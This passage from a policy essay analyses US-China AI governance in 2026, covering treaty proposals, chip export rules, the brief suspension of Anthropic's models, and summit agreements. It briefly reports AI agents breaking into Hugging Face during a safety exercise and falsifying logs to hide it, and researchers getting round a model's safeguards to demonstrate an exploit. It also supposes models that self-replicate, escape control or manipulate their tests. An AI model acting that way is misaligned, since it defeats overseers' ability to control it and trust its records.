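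FATF's record also suggests that its lists work best against countries that members can cut off without much harm to themselves. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but repeatedly declined Ukrainian requests to blacklist Russia. Blacklisting the United States or China over AI would be harder still. Trager expects both to join, particularly if their trading partners do, and on these terms they might.

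| Proposal | What a leading state gives up | How others would check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Its lead, its research secrets and sole control of its chip supply | Joint audits of chips and data centers |
| MIRI's treaty | All larger training runs, and some research | Chip monitoring, inspections and interviews |
| Miotti's treaty | Superintelligence | Satellites, intelligence and the chip supply |
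| Non-proliferation | Little, except the freedom to spread its AI and some military uses | Controls on exports and on other states' projects |
| Sisson and Jiang's rules | Some military uses of AI | No inspections |
| Trager's standards body | Some freedom to leave its companies unregulated | A review of each country's laws |

### What could make limits impossible later

Barnett asks whether governments that delay restraining AI would still be able to do so once they wanted to. The study lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and sorts them by how reversible they are. Four are reversible, such as a refusal to admit inspectors or lobbying by AI companies. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and an economy that depends on AI. Five would be almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are advances in how to build AI, through more efficient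 algorithms or entirely new methods that need much less compute. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run and copy itself without people.

The study's strongest argument is for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors can monitor training by watching some very large buildings, but once a model exists they would have to watch every small cluster that might be running a copy. Deletion would also be hard to prove, because the weights of the largest freely available models fill about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines.

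Barnett includes any system that can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, so a model can cause this problem even if it isn't a weapon. Companies are trying to build such systems. Once one exists, rules about human researchers would also lose most of their value.

Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are. The ratings are judgments, and MIRI wants a halt, so others might put some items in a milder category. A government can act on the argument without accepting all of it. Barnett recommends that governments find out where the chips are, encourage small customers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, keep the chip industry concentrated, require companies to report what their models can do, and pay for research on monitoring. A state could do most of this alone and lose little if no treaty followed. Some of these steps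 would look less neutral to Beijing, since keeping the chip industry concentrated means keeping China from building its own.

### Unequal limits

The same rules can affect countries very differently. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI compute at roughly 16 times China's, compared with five times in Martinet and colleagues' figures. Yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones.

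Suppose the United States has 16 units of compute and China has one. A limit of one unit each would force the United States to switch off 94 percent of its chips. If both countries halved their compute, the ratio would stay at 16 to 1, and China would complain that the agreement made its inferiority permanent, as the Soviet Union did about the Baruch Plan.

A ceiling on model capability would be easier for both countries to accept. China could train models as good as America's, but the United States could still run 16 copies for each Chinese one. This might produce terms like those in the earlier invented example, where a leader that refused an equal share could still accept 80 for itself and 30 for the follower. Plan A starts from such a ceiling but then spreads chips and knowledge widely, so it would require the United States to give up more than a ceiling alone would.

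Wagman proposes negotiating when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go, which would postpone the question of who gives up what. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of its own research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or a sudden jump in a company's use of chips. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of work would slow or stop. Neither side would lose anything at signing, when neither could be sure which of them a slowdown would hurt more. However, the leader would probably see the signs first, in its own laboratories, and would have a strong reason to play them down.

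### Who would enforce them

The other members would have to punish any state that broke these limits. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would also be worried enough to act against a violator, in extreme cases with military force. This seems too optimistic, because a government can stop its own companies with an order, while bombing a Chinese or American data center would risk nuclear war.

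Members can apply pressure more safely by restricting trade. China still relies heavily on American chips, and losing them would hurt it. The United States is less exposed, but its companies need chips from Taiwan, and Taiwan's factories need machines from the Netherlands. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could therefore delay American AI for years. Taiwan is very unlikely to do so, because it depends on the United States for its defense against China.

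The most reliable penalty for a breach is probably that the other side would resume its own program. Either government could do this without a court or allies, on the day it discovered the breach. The penalty works as long as both governments prefer the deal to a race and they discover a breach before the cheater is too far ahead to catch.

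## What the United States and China have agreed to and refused

The American and Chinese governments have so far accepted much less than most plans for mutual limits would require. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in major military decisions. That year the United States also barred foreigners from two of its best models for more than two weeks and extended its chip controls to data centers worldwide. Both the agreements and the restrictions are evidence of what a leading state might give up, but actions that require it to sacrifice something are stronger evidence.

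### Who holds what

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal says the AI world is currently bipolar. He puts the United States' share of compute in May 2025 at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, the same figures that Martinet and colleagues give. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models, China had 15 and Europe had three.

These shares are old by AI standards, and counting machines by location leaves out any American chips that Chinese companies rent in third countries. The 80,000 Hours estimate puts the United States much further ahead in compute, but only about six and a half months ahead in models.

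Middle powers such as the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to lead in some part of the industry, perhaps chips, energy or data centers, and hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. Segal doubts this will be enough. These countries may never catch up if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and electricity, or if AI starts to improve itself quickly. China has been courting some of the countries further behind. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

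The American government owns very little of what makes the United States the leader in AI. It spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Its control over the technology therefore depends on its power to give companies orders, and in 2026 it used that power in new ways.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's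 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get from China.

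On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official testing. In the same period, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

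No foreign government had a say in any of this. If an ally relied on American AI under a promise of shared benefits, Washington could withdraw it in an evening, leaving the ally no better placed than China. But the order lasted only 18 days and responded to a particular security problem, so it doesn't show that the government wants to keep the best models at home permanently. The order does show that the United States can stop the use of a leading model within hours. A host would need that ability to carry out an agreed pause, and nobody had seen the American government use it before.

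### Controls that follow the chips abroad

American rules already kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. On November 15, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule to stop such rentals. It took effect on November 19, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

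Anyone sending advanced American chips to a data center, in any country, now needs a license if the data center will give a Chinese company more than a fixed amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and it also applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. In a year, 750 H100s could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations, about ten times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a training run. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a respectable model, though probably not one that competes with the leading models.

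The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data center operator in Malaysia that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need American permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its rules, so the change considerably extends American authority over computers that others own in other countries. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States that report what they ship. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that licenses are now required for the United Arab Emirates too, unless all the parties involved are preapproved.

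One part of the rule loosens American control by abolishing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days and the government never enforced. This also removes a standing control on the export of model weights. The government evidently thinks the priority is to control chips. That may be right, since chips are much easier to count, but licensing cannot recover weights once a company has sent them abroad.

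The US government is divided over chip policy toward China. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes as a sign of a split between agencies. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Lutnick, whose department issued the rule, has favored selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. It also reports that Trump said on November 20 that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could live with none going, but that the Chinese would then make their own. Given these disagreements, a Chinese negotiator would have reason to wonder how long any American promise about chips would last.

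At the same press conference, Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centers outside the country. He cited no law or order, and the statement is hard to reconcile with a rule from the day before that made it easier for American companies than for others to take chips to Malaysia or Brazil. If he meant it and carried it out, he would rule out the data centers abroad that Bostrom and Forethought hope would reassure other states.

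China also uses its position as a host. Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China has fewer chips to withhold, so its restrictions matter less to other countries, but they suggest it would guard a lead in much the same way.

### The Washington summit

In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to start a formal dialogue on AI. Bessent said they would work out a "protocol", in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments have an obvious interest in that, and neither would have to give up its own models.

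Xi came to Washington in late September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with a next exchange by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government announcing the same two things but calling the technology AI. Public reports don't make clear whether the November exchange took place.

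Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now calls all AI, including today's chatbots, "super intelligence". This gives another meaning to a term that treaty negotiators would already have had to define.

Neither government has explained how the incident channel will work. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the American announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also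 interviewed by VOA, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't share information it doesn't have. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. This would take more work than setting up a telephone line, but the result would be useful to both countries even if they never called each other. Each government would still choose what to disclose, though, and an American official who learned that a secret military model had escaped its developers' control would have strong reasons not to tell China.

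US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the Trump-Xi summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree to much more than this. The United States is reluctant to stop while it is ahead, and China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it has little wish to accept second place.

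### The Shenzhen meeting

Eight weeks later Trump seemed to have changed his mind about regulation. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, he said that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes what they agreed on as "minimum guardrails". The governments have not announced what the guardrails will cover, when they will negotiate them or how they will apply them. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

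Bessent described the one specific result to CNBC, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more broadly that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The main evidence for the military promise is therefore Bessent's account.

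If both governments stand by it, the promise goes further than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It resembles the rules that Sisson and Jiang proposed in September and has the same weakness, since nobody will inspect the software. The word "major" is also vague enough that a general who approved an attack once and then let AI choose the targets for hours could claim that a person was involved. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced five days after the Washington summit. Bessent said that the promise had nothing to do with competition.

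Trump also told the other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position is fairly consistent with the guardrails, because he is willing to settle some things with Xi directly but not to let a larger group of countries write rules for American companies.

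### What each government says it wants

Trump has said repeatedly since September that whoever wins AI wins, including on the day he announced the joint guardrails. Bessent justifies trying to win on defensive grounds, saying that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay ahead and supply the defenses. By this reasoning, even a government that worries a great deal about safety should refuse to slow down. The argument is somewhat persuasive about the threat from criminals who use last year's freely available models. It is less persuasive about the danger that a leading laboratory loses control of its own system, because staying ahead does nothing to prevent that.

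In September China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" and trying to monopolize computing power. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". Both statements appear in Common Dreams, an American progressive news site. The monopoly charge is exaggerated, because American companies sell chips to much of the world and China makes its own. But the November rule gives the US government a say over who may rent large numbers of American chips anywhere, which is close to what the ministry alleged.

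Xi's tone is milder. At the White House, he described healthy competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not one with winners and losers, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. China is in second place, so it is natural for Xi to describe the race this way. His government also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Guo explained in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

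In 1946 the United States could count on a UN majority and favored majority votes on atomic energy. China now has partners across the Global South and would do well in many UN votes, while the United States would often lose. Each country has preferred the institution where it expected to win, so China's support for the UN is weak evidence that it would hand over its own AI systems. Neither government has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centers.

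### The companies' offers to slow down

In mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies committed to slowing AI development, which prompted the Atlantic Council to publish *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay for slowing down in certain ways. He then told CBS News that the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China did not honor a slowdown.

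A rough calculation shows why this worries him. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept up their usual pace, the Americans would make six months of progress in twelve, and a lead of six and a half months would shrink to about two weeks. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on copying American methods, because they would have less to copy, or if American companies used the year to add chips that China cannot get. Still, a company that slows down alone for a year would lose most of its country's lead, and it can't ask its government to verify anything in China.

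The offers also differ from a national concession because, as the June order showed, the government has the final say over the companies' models. A company can promise to train its models more slowly, but if the government decided that a slowdown endangered the country, it could press the company to speed up. Trump gave no sign of wanting to accept the offers. He played down the danger and said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

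Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's worry by urging Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He compared this to the agreement that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. Chang Jun Yan, a military scholar in Singapore, told the BBC that a deal on AI would be "next to impossible" because each state counts AI among its core security interests.

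Chang may be too pessimistic, since missiles were a core security interest too. But Sanders's comparison is also less encouraging than it sounds, because the 1987 treaty covered only one class of missile. A pause on advanced AI would stop the research that each side hopes will put it ahead, and Reagan had refused that kind of concession at Reykjavik.

### How far these steps go

The table places each step on the scale from sharing benefits to handing over the systems.

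| Step | What a government gives up | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring foreign access to Fable 5, July | Nothing lasting; it can stop access again | Sharing benefits |
| Selling older chips to China | A little of its lead in hardware | Sharing benefits |
| AI dialogue, September | Officials' time | Below sharing benefits |
| Incident channel, September | Some secrecy about accidents, if it reports them | Short of admitting inspectors |
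| People in major military decisions, November | Some military uses of AI | A promise about use, without inspectors |
| Joint guardrails, November | Nothing so far | Depends on their content |
| Companies' slowdown offers, September | Nothing; the companies would bear the cost | Not a concession by a state |

No step gives another country a vote or any control over the systems.

People who see the beginnings of real limits here can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test that August. Small arrangements also create officials whose job is to keep talking. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts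 suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The American and Chinese armed forces are also due to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Within two months, Trump moved from leaving regulation unchanged to promising joint guardrails.

The steps in the table may be empty talk. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons led to almost nothing for a year and a half. Both governments gave up little by making it, since each would want to keep machines from starting a war whatever the other did. A government determined to race to the end could have taken every one of these steps. It might even welcome an incident channel, because racing makes accidents more likely.

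So far, the evidence favors the skeptics. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American action with real costs was the chip rule, which disrupted business for allies and American companies in order to hold China back. But tight chip controls do not necessarily rule out a bargain. China badly wants them relaxed, and this president or a later one could offer to do that in exchange for inspections.

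Trump has openly rejected global rules, which is fairly good evidence that his government would not accept joint control that gave other countries a vote. But nobody knows whether Washington would accept inspected limits, because China has not publicly offered to open its data centers if America opens its own. In the 1940s, too, the United States never had to show whether it would carry out the last stage of its plan.

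Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit, at Trump's golf club near Miami. Both plan to attend, according to the White House announcement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). An agreed list of incidents that each side must report would be a modest result, but it would give the channel a specific use. If the two governments let each other's experts visit even one AI data center, it would be the first time either had admitted inspectors to check a limit on AI.
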